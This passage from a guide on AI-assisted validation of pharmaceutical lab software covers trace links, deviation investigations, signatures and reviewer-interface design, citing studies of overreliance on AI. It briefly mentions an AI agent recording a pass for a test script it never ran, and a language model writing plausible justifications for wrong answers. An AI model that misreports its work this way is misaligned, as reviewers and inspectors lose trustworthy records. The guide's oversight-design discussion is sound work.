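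Models also do better with broad questions than with detailed ones. *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts* (2025) tested two models on tracing requirements to the code of small games. The models answered yes-or-no questions correctly about 95 percent of the time. When they had to identify the relevant lines, GPT-4o's precision was 67 percent and its recall 79 percent. Linking a test to URS-042 resembles the yes-or-no task, so a tool that does it well may still do considerably worse at linking a test step to the claim about the old value, which resembles finding the lines.

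Most of these models are old or small. Huang and colleagues used one that runs on a single graphics processor because the requirements could not leave the company. Today's best models would probably do better, but a company will need its own figures. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* gives no recall for links in a real software project because nobody has a complete list of the true links. Henrichmann suggests running a new tool on validation packages that the company has already completed and trusts. The confirmed links in those packages provide such a list, although people may have missed some.

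### What does a wrong link cost the reviewer?

Research on trace links usually gives more weight to recall than to precision, because a person can discard false links but may never notice missing ones. Alturayeif and colleagues make this argument but acknowledge that some practitioners worry more about false links. In validation, which of the two matters more depends on what the company uses the links for.

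When the company looks for untested requirements, false links are more dangerous than missed ones. If the tool misses a link to an existing test, the requirement appears on the untested list, and somebody finds the test or writes a duplicate, which wastes an hour at most. If a reviewer confirms a false link, the requirement disappears from the list and nobody has a reason to look at it again.

When the company assesses a change, missed links are more dangerous than false ones. If the reason field is not linked to test B, a change to that field will not mark the test as suspect, and an outdated test stays in use. A false link only makes somebody check a test that the change did not affect.

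Suppose a package has 100 true links and the tool performs as it did on EasyClinic's test cases. It would propose about 160 links, 93 of them right and 67 wrong, and would miss seven true links. At two minutes per link, the reviewer needs more than five hours to check the proposals. If the reviewer wrongly confirms one in ten of the false links, about seven enter the matrix. Most of the missed links will show up on the untested list, but each false link in the matrix may make an untested claim look tested.

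A confidence threshold can shift this balance. Huang and colleagues had the model assign a confidence value to each proposed link. Without a threshold, the reviewer would have had 359 proposed links to check, of which 67 were true. Keeping only those with full confidence left 145, of which 49 were true, so the filter removed two-thirds of the false links and about a quarter of the true ones. A company could use the strict threshold when checking coverage and a looser one when assessing changes. The threshold allows only coarse adjustment, though, because nearly all the confidence values were 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00.

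### Do claim-level links cost too much to maintain?

A validation manager might reasonably object that seven claims for one requirement means seven times the paperwork. If 400 requirements average five claims each, the company has to maintain at least 2,000 links, where a simple matrix would need 400. It may not keep them all up to date, and an outdated matrix that looks precise could be worse than a crude one.

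The company needs claim-level links only for high-risk requirements. If 100 of the 400 requirements are high risk, splitting those into claims gives 500 links, and the other 300 requirements need one link each. The total of 800 is twice as many as in the simple matrix, whereas splitting every requirement would give five times as many. For the 100 high-risk requirements, a reviewer already has to compare every test step with the requirement, so the links mostly record work that has to happen anyway. If confirming them takes much longer than the review used to take, the earlier reviews were probably not checking each claim.

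Claim-level links also reduce the work after a change. When the rule about reasons changes, only tests A and B become suspect. If all six tests were linked only to URS-042 as a whole, someone would have to re-examine all six. The more often the vendor updates a system, the more work this avoids.

The objection is strongest while requirements are still in draft. A team that splits them before the wording settles will redo the split several times, so it should wait until just before approval. AI can propose the split, and the reviewer can quickly check that every word of the requirement appears in a claim. For a new system, writing one claim per requirement from the start is simpler still because it removes the extra level. For an old system with hundreds of compound requirements, the company can split each high-risk requirement the next time that requirement changes.

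## How should deviations and approvals be handled when AI has contributed?

Suppose a tester running test B on the tablet manufacturer's LIMS changes a result, leaves the reason blank and presses save. The LIMS should reject the change, but it saves it. The trace links show that the failure concerns the sixth claim in URS-042, but not whether the fault lies in the LIMS or in the AI-drafted test.

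The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), which covers qualification and validation in the EU guide, treats a result that fails its predefined acceptance criteria as a deviation and requires the company to investigate it fully. Draft Annex 11 would apply Annex 15's general principles to software. ISPE (2025) wants the draft's reference to Annex 15 removed because it considers much of the annex's detail outdated for modern IT systems. Inspectors are already revising Annex 15, according to EMA's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026). Even if the details change, a company would be unwise to leave a failed test uninvestigated.

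### A failed test, from record to closure

Before anyone tries to explain the failure, the tester records what happened, including screenshots, the versions of the test and the LIMS, the account used and the time. Running the test again at this point would be a mistake, because a pass would leave the first failure unexplained and the second run might change the data that could explain it.

Next, an investigator works out where the fault lies. There are at least four possibilities, and more than one can be true:

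| Possible fault | What the investigator might find | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| The LIMS | The "reason required" setting is off, or it is on and the LIMS ignores it. | The configuration or the software |
| The test run | The access log shows that the tester used an old copy of the LIMS. | The run, by repeating it on the right copy |
| The AI's draft | The steps have the tester enter a new result instead of changing a saved one, so no reason was necessary. | The test case |
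| The requirement | URS-042 does not define whether correcting a typing error before approval counts as a change. | The requirement, then the test |

When a test written by AI fails, an investigator should blame the expected result only if it conflicts with the approved requirement. The behaviour of the LIMS is not evidence for or against the expected result, because the test checks whether that behaviour is right. The team may be tempted to blame the AI's draft because they can edit the expected result in a minute and keep the release date, whereas a fault in the LIMS could take the supplier weeks to fix. Under Annex 15, significantly changing an acceptance criterion during testing is itself a deviation and needs a scientific justification.

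If the investigator finds that the setting is off, they can follow the trace links to every claim and test that depends on it. Test A passed only because both analysts typed a reason, so it offers no reassurance. Since the LIMS is not yet in use, the fault has affected no batches. If the LIMS were already in use, the laboratory would also have to search for changes made without a reason and check whether any concerned a batch it had sold.

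An administrator turns the setting on through change control, and the team reruns test B and any other test whose links have become suspect. The failed result stays on file with the new one. A pass shows that the setting now works, but not why it was off. If the administrator copied the setting from a template, the next laboratory to use that template will have the same problem, so the CAPA must correct the template. To verify that the CAPA worked, someone can check the next system configured from the template.

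Rayal, the GSK vice president, considers human involvement critical at the end of testing, when people review all AI-generated output and confirm that the team has fully fixed the defects (Rayal and O'Connell). If an AI writes the closing summary for this deviation, the reviewer should open the evidence from the rerun rather than rely on the summary.

### When should the investigator read the AI's suggested cause?

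Many companies will have a tool that reads the deviation and proposes a cause within seconds. The investigator should read the proposal only after looking at the evidence and writing down some possible explanations. In experiments, doctors did worse after seeing wrong advice. Wrong advice can do further harm in an investigation, because the suspected cause determines which evidence people collect.

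If the tool suggests that the tester used the wrong account, for example, the investigator will check the login first. The tester may have used an unusual account, so the explanation sounds complete. Meanwhile, somebody resets the test environment for the next run and erases the configuration that would have shown the real cause. A reviewer can check a drafted test against an approved requirement, but no approved document gives the correct cause of a deviation.

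If past investigators often settled for "human error" as the cause because it was quick, a tool trained on their deviation reports will tend to suggest it too. Each accepted suggestion then adds another such report to the files.

Investigators still have good reason to read the AI's proposal after listing their own possible causes. Rayal believes that AI is most valuable in risk analysis for suggesting failures a team might overlook, while the team decides which are credible. AI could also suggest overlooked causes of a deviation. An investigator who has written "setting off" and "wrong copy of the LIMS" might not have thought of a bulk-edit screen that bypasses the rule. Reading the AI's list second keeps most of this benefit and takes perhaps 15 more minutes. No published experiment appears to have tested this order on deviation investigations, so the advice rests on reasoning and on studies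 of other tasks.

### When is an AI error itself a deviation?

An error that a reviewer catches in a draft is not normally a deviation, because nobody has approved the draft yet. The reviewer should log the error and send the draft back. If every such error required a deviation report, some reviewers would avoid the paperwork by fixing the text themselves without logging the error.

An error in an approved document is a deviation if it means that the test does not do what the validation plan requires. Even when the AI's output turns out to be right, there is a deviation if the team uses the tool outside its approved intended use, if the supplier changes the model without change control, or if an agent records a pass for a script it never ran. That record is false even if the script passes in a later run.

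An AI error can also have relatives. Suppose a tester finds that an approved test for another LIMS screen expects an audit trail entry without a reason. The provenance record, which stores how the AI made each output, shows that the tool took this expected result from the faulty configuration. It also shows what else could share the error:

- 12 tests that used the same configuration document
- 90 tests that used the same instructions
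- 400 tests from the same version of the model

To narrow the search, the team can rerun the task with a corrected configuration document. It should do this several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the error disappears, the team should examine the 12 tests first. But the instructions may also be at fault, because they let the tool copy an expected result from the configuration when URS-042 required something else. In that case, the team has to examine all 90. If it cannot find the cause, it should start with the high-risk tests among the 400.

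American drug makers already search this way when a batch fails. eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires them to extend the investigation to other batches and products that the failure may have affected. The rule covers medicines, but the same reasoning applies to test documents. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* gives the example of an audit that finds a problem with a mixing step. The company must change all the affected procedures and keep any investigation of related batches available to inspectors.

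If an approved document contains an error, the reviewer missed it too. The team should therefore re-examine some of the other documents that reviewer approved around the same time, particularly if the reviewer had too many to read. Managers should make clear that they are looking for errors, not someone to blame, or people will stop reporting errors.

### A site with no high-risk deviations

When people approve AI outputs one at a time, an error can go unnoticed for a long time. In a case Sachin Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online, a packaging site used a deviation classifier trained on data from a sterile site. The classifier never rated a packaging deviation above "medium", and nobody noticed until a periodic review compared a few months of ratings. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how common it is.

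The approvers had no obvious reason to object. Suppose that one deviation in ten at a typical site is high risk. A "medium" rating is then nothing unusual, and even ten deviations in a row without a "high" would happen about a third of the time. Fifty in a row would happen by chance about once in 200 times. Nobody who opens one deviation, approves it and moves on to the next can see that run. (A packaging site might also have fewer serious events, so the pattern is a reason to look at the deviations again, not proof that the ratings are wrong.)

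The client now requires a formal change and assessment for each new site. This would have prevented the original mistake, because the assessment would have compared packaging events with the training data. But it works only if the company notices that something has changed. A sterile site might start packaging its own products, or its staff might start writing reports in another language, without anyone seeing this as a new use of the tool. The change procedure should therefore also list new kinds of products, events and reports as triggers.

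Changing the procedure doesn't correct past ratings, so a company in this position should have people rate all of the site's earlier deviations again without the tool. Any that turn out to be high risk need the investigation they never had, including a check on the batches involved. Under the European Commission's draft Annex 11, companies would set the frequency of periodic reviews according to risk. But if this review had been a year later, the site would have had another year of wrong ratings.

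### What does each signature mean when AI wrote the draft?

Annex 15 requires "appropriate personnel" to approve validation documents and leaves the company to define who they are. A test case usually has an author, a technical reviewer and a quality approver. If an AI wrote the draft, their signatures could have these meanings:

| Role | What the person does | What the signature attests |
|---|---|---|
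| Author | Chooses the sources and instructions, reads the whole draft and corrects it | "I can explain and defend every step as my own work." |
| Technical reviewer | Compares the test with the requirement, its risks and the specifications | "This test would fail if a claim linked to it were false." |
| Quality approver | Checks that the reviewer was competent and independent and that no objection is still open | "The review followed our procedure, and the team may use this test." |

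AI changes the author's role most. Someone who writes a test from scratch has to think about how the LIMS could fail, and the technical reviewer then thinks about it again. If the author only generates the test with AI and forwards it, the technical reviewer is the first person to think about how the LIMS could fail, so the company has lost one of its checks even though the signature page still has three names.

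For some production steps, such as weighing ingredients, the US rules in eCFR's *Part 211* (1978) normally require one person to do the work and another to check it. Automated equipment can do the work instead if one person checks that it performed properly and the company routinely calibrates, inspects or checks the equipment under a written programme. The rules do not cover test drafting, but a company could apply the same condition and accept AI as a substitute for a careful author only once it knows how often the AI's drafts are wrong.

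Separation of duties keeps people from approving their own work. Under draft Annex 11, users involved in manufacturing activities would not have administrative privileges, and people would not review audit trails of their own activities. A validation team can extend this to AI. The person who wrote the tool's instructions should not be the only technical reviewer of its drafts, and the tool's account should have no permission to approve anything. The person who approved a test should not investigate its failure, because they have an interest in finding that the tester made a mistake. In a team of three, people can swap roles from one document to the next.

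### Can the reviewer say no?

The quality unit has legal authority to reject as well as approve. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch* (2025) similarly defines human oversight as including the ability to intervene.

A company can formally give reviewers the power to reject AI outputs but discourage them from using it. Mondaq's *The Difference Between An AI Control And A Description Of One* asks whether the reviewer can reject an output "without penalty". The penalty may be as small as a weekly project report that lists each rejection as a delay beside the reviewer's name but omits approvals. A project manager might also send the rejected draft unchanged to a more agreeable colleague. The approval software can prevent this by blocking a rejected draft until the person who rejected it accepts a new version. If the quality unit overrules the rejection, it should give a written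 reason signed by a named person.

### Conditional release and supplier documents

Sometimes a company wants to start using a system before it has resolved every problem. Annex 15 allows a project to move to its next stage with open deviations if a documented assessment finds no significant effect on the next activity. Clause 9.8 of draft Annex 11 would go further and let the company start using the system if the assessment rules out any effect on product quality, patient safety or data integrity. The validation report would have to state that the approval is conditional, and the company would have to follow up the remaining actions closely.

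A wrong menu colour could easily meet this criterion, but the failure of test B could not, because the LIMS would store changes without the reasons for them from its first day of use.

Conditional release under clause 9.8 is a poor fit for unfinished review. The clause covers unmet acceptance criteria and deviations that the company has not fully addressed. In both cases, the company knows what is wrong and can assess the consequences. If a team with a late AI-drafted package releases the LIMS now and reviews the last 60 test cases next month, it cannot assess the consequences of errors in those tests before release, because nobody has read them.

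Suppliers often provide test documents with their software, and may well have used AI to write them. Under clause 9.9, the company would remain fully accountable. It would have to review the documents carefully, authorise their use, and consider whether they cover its installed version and its own processes. Under clause 7.4, it must also be able to explain the documentation from its own facility, although the supplier may help. If an inspector asks why a supplier's test uses only one analyst account, it is not enough to answer that the supplier's AI wrote it that way. The contract can require the supplier to disclose which documents an AI drafted and who reviewed them.

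ISPE objects to a related clause, 6.3, under which the company would take ownership of a supplier's requirements document. It argues that this creates a duplicate that is hard to control, and that a company should be able to refer to the supplier's original if it fits. That makes sense for standard functions, since copying a good document can only introduce errors. The company would still have to review the document, because ISPE's own wording would have it check at every change and periodic review that the document still applies.

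### How does approval become nominal?

Mondaq notes that a policy may require approval while the workflow makes it effectively automatic. In validation software, for example, an approver can tick a "select all" box, enter a password, and put a valid signature on each of 400 test cases.

Deadlines have the same effect more gradually. Suppose drafting 400 tests used to take six weeks and an AI now does it in a day. The project manager sets the release date six weeks earlier, but the review still needs 40 hours. If the drafts arrive late and the reviewer has five hours on a Friday afternoon, that leaves 45 seconds per test. Twelve testers are booked to run the tests on Monday, so a reviewer who rejects tests has to explain to the testers why they have no work.

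Telling reviewers to be careful will not help much here, but gates in the software and the project plan can:

- The software accepts signatures for high-risk tests only one at a time, and only after the reviewer has confirmed or rejected the link to each claim.
- Approvers can sign low-risk tests as a group once somebody has reviewed the planned sample.
- The plan reserves a number of hours for review, counted from the day the drafts arrive. If they arrive late, testing starts late.
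- Nobody, including an AI agent, can run a test for the record before its approval.
- Only a named member of the quality unit can bypass a gate, and doing so is a deviation.

An approval gate that requires the reviewer to do some work is better than one that measures time. If the software requires three minutes on each page, a busy reviewer will open the page and answer emails. If it requires the reviewer to confirm seven claims instead, that can also become mechanical, but each confirmation is a specific statement that someone can later find to be wrong.

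ISPE opposes one of these gates, the requirement for approved test scripts in clause 9.7 of draft Annex 11, because it believes this would rule out unscripted and automated testing. It argues that scripts need no separate approval if competent people write them under an approved plan. This is reasonable when an experienced tester explores the LIMS looking for faults. The argument is much weaker for AI drafts because it depends on the competence of whoever wrote the script. A company could still apply it where a competent person has checked an AI's script thoroughly enough to sign as its author, but high-risk functions would then have only one human check.

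### One accountable signer or several reviewers?

Some people would make one person fully responsible for an AI-drafted document, so that nobody can assume a colleague has checked it. Others want several reviewers because each will notice different errors. Regulators have used both approaches. FDA asked Purolea to have an authorised representative of the quality unit give clearance, while the EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them.

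A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses, but people may check less when they know that somebody else is checking too. If one person finds 70 percent of the errors, two who work equally well and independently will together find 91 percent. If each finds only 45 percent because they are relying on the other, they will together find about 70 percent, which is no more than one person would have found alone.

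There is some evidence that this happens. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* summarises two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In other experiments, on supervising automated decisions in a chemical plant, people working in pairs checked fewer decisions than people working alone. In one of these, the number of decisions checked by at least one partner was no higher than the number checked by a person working alone. The research is sparse, and the people in these experiments worked at the same time. Validation documents are signed in sequence, so the quality approver can see that the technical reviewer has already signed. That could make the approver more relaxed, but these experiments do not show whether it does.

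According to *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, people can also feel less responsible when they share a task with an automated system. A single signer may therefore rely on the AI much as one of two signers relies on the other.

Most documents are probably best reviewed by several people, with one clearly accountable for each question. The technical reviewer alone is accountable for whether the test would detect a fault, and the quality approver for whether the review was independent and complete, so neither can assume that the other is doing the same job. For the few decisions where an error could be most serious, such as whether an audit trail fault found after release has affected any batch, the company can assign two technical reviewers. They should work separately and record their findings before seeing each other's.

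## What should a reviewer be shown, and in what order?

Two technical reviewers who work separately can still make the same mistake if both start with the AI's draft and its argument for it. A reviewer should first see the requirement and the evidence, and write down what a good test must catch. The reviewer should then see the AI's test, followed by the AI's explanation and confidence score, if these are shown at all. Experiments support parts of this order, but most participants answered quiz questions, solved puzzles or checked short texts, and none reviewed validation documents.

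### The review package

The review package is everything the company puts in front of the reviewer for one decision. For the AI's test of URS-042, it has seven parts:

| Part | For URS-042 | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Question to decide | "Would this test fail if the audit trail broke URS-042?" | "Please review" tends to produce comments on wording. |
| Requirement and its risk | The full text, rated high because an analyst could hide a failing result | It gives the reviewer a standard and a reason to look hard. |
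| Exact source passages | The paragraphs on audit trail settings and user roles, with section and version | The reviewer can check a step in seconds. |
| Differences from the last approved version | Changed words in the requirement beside changed words in the test | A change may appear in one and not the other. |
| What the AI was not given | The risk assessment | It suggests what the draft may have left out. |
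| Open deviations | On another screen, the LIMS saved a change without a reason. | The test should cover known weaknesses. |
| Results of automated checks | "The quoted passage exists in version 3. No step uses a second account." | The reviewer need not repeat them and can see what they did not cover. |

The source passages should appear on the page, because many people never open links. An AI that chooses its own excerpt may leave out words that its test steps don't cover, as the drafting tool did when it quoted only the start of URS-042. It is safer to show the whole requirement and have the software highlight any words that the AI has not linked to a test step. For URS-042, the software would highlight "with user, old and new value, time and reason, and no user can edit that record".

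A comparison of versions can mislead if it covers only the test. If the company has revised the requirement but not the test, the comparison shows no changes even though the test is outdated. The list of missing inputs should come from the system's log of the files it supplied to the AI, because the AI's account of what it read may be wrong.

Until the reviewer has saved a first judgement, the company should hide the AI's confidence score, its summary of its own work, and the share of its earlier drafts that people approved. All three suggest that the draft is good without giving the reviewer anything to check. The company should also hide any colleague's verdict, and it should hide irrelevant documents because they make the useful passages harder to find. The reviewer can open any of this afterwards, because the AI's summary sometimes contains a good point.

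### Does it help to judge first?

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient about a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked for it.

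On the questions the AI got wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time. Those who saw its suggestion immediately were right 8 percent of the time, and those in the forcing groups 27 percent. Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the trial does not show that judging before seeing the suggestion works better than waiting for it.

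Across all questions combined, forcing made no difference, so people apparently lost as much on the right suggestions as they gained on the wrong ones. That trade-off would still be worthwhile for a high-risk test, because sending back a sound draft wastes perhaps an hour, while approving a faulty one can put a defective audit trail into use.

More recent studies give only modest support for asking reviewers to make a first judgement before they see the AI's answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37.0 percent right on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing its explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. People who felt surer of their first answer were less likely to switch to a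 conflicting one from the AI, so a hurried first judgement may offer little protection. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show the effect of the order.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, even pathology experts who had already recorded their own estimates moved their final ones, on average, about halfway towards the AI's. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. The software should therefore lock the reviewer's first judgement and keep it on screen, so that the reviewer can see when they are abandoning it and ask why.

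### Forcing questions and written reasons

Henrichmann would replace the "approve" button with a short written justification (Henrichmann and O'Connell). This advice is based on professional experience, not a trial. The nearest experiment tested questions about an AI's plan, and its results should make a company cautious.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group had to name an assumption behind a step of the plan, and another had to say what would happen if the most critical step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

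The group that named assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than the group that answered the what-if question. The paper concludes that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but no group differed significantly from the control group, who just clicked "Proceed". In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who named assumptions did worse than the control group, with 55 percent lower odds of judging a draft correctly.

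Every group in this experiment wrote feedback on the draft, so the experiment cannot show whether writing a reason helps. Participants answered the forcing questions after seeing the AI's work. Asking a reviewer what would break URS-042 before they see any test might work better, but the experiment did not try this.

If a company does require reasons, it should require them for approvals as well as rejections, so that approving is not the easier choice.

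### When do explanations help?

An AI's explanation can help a reviewer find an error or make the error more convincing. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

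In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was usually right 80 percent of the time. In some versions, the AI highlighted its route, and a wrong route visibly passed through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because following them was almost as much work as solving the maze. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

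These explanations were unusually honest, since a wrong answer always came with a visible fault. A language model can write a fluent explanation in which the fault is hard to see. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with an answer from a language model, which was wrong half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both:

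| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, which is why the wrong answers were so persuasive. Explanations made people agree more with the AI's answers, whether or not they were right. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed most of that benefit. This is a good reason to show a validation reviewer the source passages before the AI's explanation.

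However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the answer they were shown was wrong, people ended up right 37 percent of the time if they opened a source and 24 percent if they did not. Some of that gap may exist because people who check sources differ from those who don't. People also took longer when they checked, averaging 2.1 minutes per question instead of 1.1.

Explanations from language models can still be valuable. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right six times out of ten. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5 percent and corrected 27.5 percent of its errors. Those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5 percent and corrected 47.5 percent of its errors. A plausible reason is that arguments about logic questions are easy to check, because everything needed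 to check them is in the question itself. In a separate experiment with visual puzzles, explanations gave no significant benefit. The groups had only 20 people each, and even the best group let more than half of the AI's errors through.

A longer explanation is a poor substitute for one the reviewer can check. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and others with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The type of explanation may matter little. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that it substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

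A useful explanation of a drafted test points to something the reviewer can look at. A reviewer can verify "Step 6 checks the old value" in ten seconds, and will notice if it doesn't, whereas verifying "This test provides comprehensive assurance of audit trail functionality" would take a full review. The drafting tool should therefore produce a short list that pairs each claim in URS-042 with a test step, or with "none" where there is no such step.

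### A written rationale is not evidence of how the AI worked

A language model can justify an answer with reasoning it didn't use to reach it. To prepare their experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It produced an explanation every time, and only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory.

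Evidence of how an AI reached an output has to come from something other than the AI's own explanation. For a deviation classifier, PIC/S's draft Annex 22 would have the company record during testing which features of the data contributed to each classification. It names two methods, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. They could show that a "minor" rating for the warm refrigerator depended mostly on the length of the report, even if a written rationale cited stability data.

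For a drafted test, the team can remove "old value" from a copy of URS-042, have the AI draft the test again several times, and see whether the check on the old value disappears. If the check stays, the AI probably took it from somewhere else, such as the LIMS configuration. This is too slow for every review but is useful when several drafts contain the same mistake.

A reviewer deciding about one test seldom needs to know which sources the AI used. Whether the test would catch a faulty audit trail depends on the steps in the test. An AI can use all the right sources and still write a test that misses a fault, or it can copy a good test from an old project without reading the requirement.

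### Confidence scores and highlighted uncertainty

Confidence scores are meant to help people judge when to be careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlights on the words the model was least certain about.

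None of these displays improved accuracy, which stayed between 62 and 66 percent. The word highlights increased how often people agreed with the model, from 67 to 73 percent of cases. People shown scores for each step opened source links for 32 percent of the questions, compared with 56 percent for those without scores. They may have felt that the scores made checking the sources unnecessary.

Findings from other studies differ on how strongly a score influences people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants felt surer of their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that this effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation.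 Cohen and colleagues found that accuracy on the logic questions was about the same when probabilities were shown as with the AI's answer alone.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence may be a learned way of talking, and that people may trust a precise figure too much even when such figures are accurate on average. The display also cannot flag what a test draft leaves out, because it can only mark words that exist. In the AI's test for URS-042, every step is correct and could get a high score, but the test does not check whether users can edit the audit trail.

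A company can use a classifier's confidence scores without showing them to reviewers. The draft annex would have the company log the score for each prediction when testing the classifier. If the logs show that low-scoring predictions are wrong more often, the software can send low-scoring deviations to a second expert without showing either expert the score.

### Reviewing the URS-042 test in four screens

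Together, these findings suggest a review sequence for high-risk drafts. The times are estimates for a reviewer who knows the LIMS, and no trial has measured them.

| Screen | The reviewer sees | The reviewer does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1. Requirement | The question, URS-042 and its risk, source passages, open deviations | Writes what would prove the requirement false | 6 |
| 2. Test | The AI's test beside the reviewer's locked list | Marks the step that would reveal each fault, or "none" | 6 |
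| 3. Comparison | Words without a linked step, automated checks, missing inputs, version differences, and the AI's explanation on request | Looks for faults that the list missed | 4 |
| 4. Decision | Approve, amend or reject | Chooses one and gives a reason | 2 |

On the first screen, the reviewer might write four lines:

1. Someone changes a result and no entry appears.
2. An entry lacks the user, the old or new value, the time or the reason.
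3. An entry shows the wrong user or the wrong old value.
4. An administrator can edit an entry.

The second screen shows the AI's test. Its last step, which confirms that an entry has appeared, would reveal the first fault, at least for an ordinary change by an analyst. The reviewer writes "none" beside the other three faults because no step would reveal them. A reviewer who had opened the test first might have followed its four sensible steps and thought only about whether they would run.

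The third screen lets the reviewer add anything they forgot. The AI's explanation might include a possibility that is not on the reviewer's list, such as an administrator switching off the audit trail. The reviewer adds it as a fifth line without changing the original four. The screen also shows that the AI never received the risk assessment, which may be why it wrote no test for misuse of the system.

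On the last screen, the reviewer rejects the test and writes, "Would pass if the old value or reason were missing, or if an administrator could edit entries. See lines 2 to 5." The author can act on this comment immediately. "Amend" suits small corrections, such as a wrong menu name. If a reviewer adds five new tests, somebody else should review them because the reviewer is now their author.

The whole sequence takes 18 minutes, the time allowed for each high-risk test in the risk-based plan for 400 tests. Reviewers can reuse the list from the first screen for every other test of the same requirement, so reviewing the six tests that URS-042 needs would take about 78 minutes instead of 108. A corrected test also skips the first screen, so a second review of all eight faulty high-risk tests in that plan would add a little over an hour and a half. Sound tests that reviewers wrongly sent back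 would add more time.

### What does this cost, and where is it worth it?

The method is slow, and people may not like it. In the trial by Buçinca and colleagues, participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. Participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, although more errors got through with it. A company that chooses its review software by asking reviewers which version they prefer could easily pick the version that catches fewer errors.

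Forcing also helps some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among those who enjoy such effort most. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to about 6 percent, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved on the simpler task of finding the right ingredient.

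Written reasons also become less useful over a long review. By the fortieth test, a reviewer may paste "Reviewed against requirement, acceptable" into every box, or have a chatbot write the reasons. The software can flag identical text, but reviewers will soon learn to vary it. It is better to ask for a short answer specific to each test, such as the number of the step that would reveal a fault. A reviewer can still make up a step number, but a colleague can check it in a few seconds.

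Because of these costs, the full sequence belongs where an undetected error could do serious harm:

| Output | What to require |
|---|---|
| High-risk draft, such as the test for URS-042 | All four screens |
| High-risk judgement, such as the severity of the warm refrigerator deviation | The expert rates the event from the temperature log and stability data before seeing the AI's rating, and explains the final choice if the two differ. |
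| High-risk output that software can reproduce, such as a list of untested requirements | The reviewer sees where two separate checks disagree. A first judgement would add nothing. |
| Lower-risk draft, such as the test for a menu colour | Requirement and test appear side by side, with unlinked words highlighted. Approving and rejecting take the same effort. A sample goes through all four screens. |
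| Lower-risk judgement, such as whether to fix a spelling mistake before release | The evidence and the AI's proposal appear together, and the reviewer gives a short reason. |

Recommendations in a live system are the hardest to fit into this scheme because there are so many. If a first judgement adds five minutes to each of 1,000 deviations a month, the company needs about 83 more hours of expert time a month. It could ask for a first judgement only on events that might be serious and on a random sample of the others. For the rest, it could show the evidence beside the AI's rating. It should identify the potentially serious events by facts such as the product involved or the length of a temperature excursion, not by the AI's rating.

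## What must the audit trail and version history record?

A reviewer who rejects the AI's test for URS-042 leaves a locked list of faults, a decision and a reason. Two years later, an inspector may ask which version of the test the reviewer saw, which model wrote it and which documents the model was given. US law already requires part of this record, but no rule in force clearly requires all of it.

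### Binding rules, drafts and guidance

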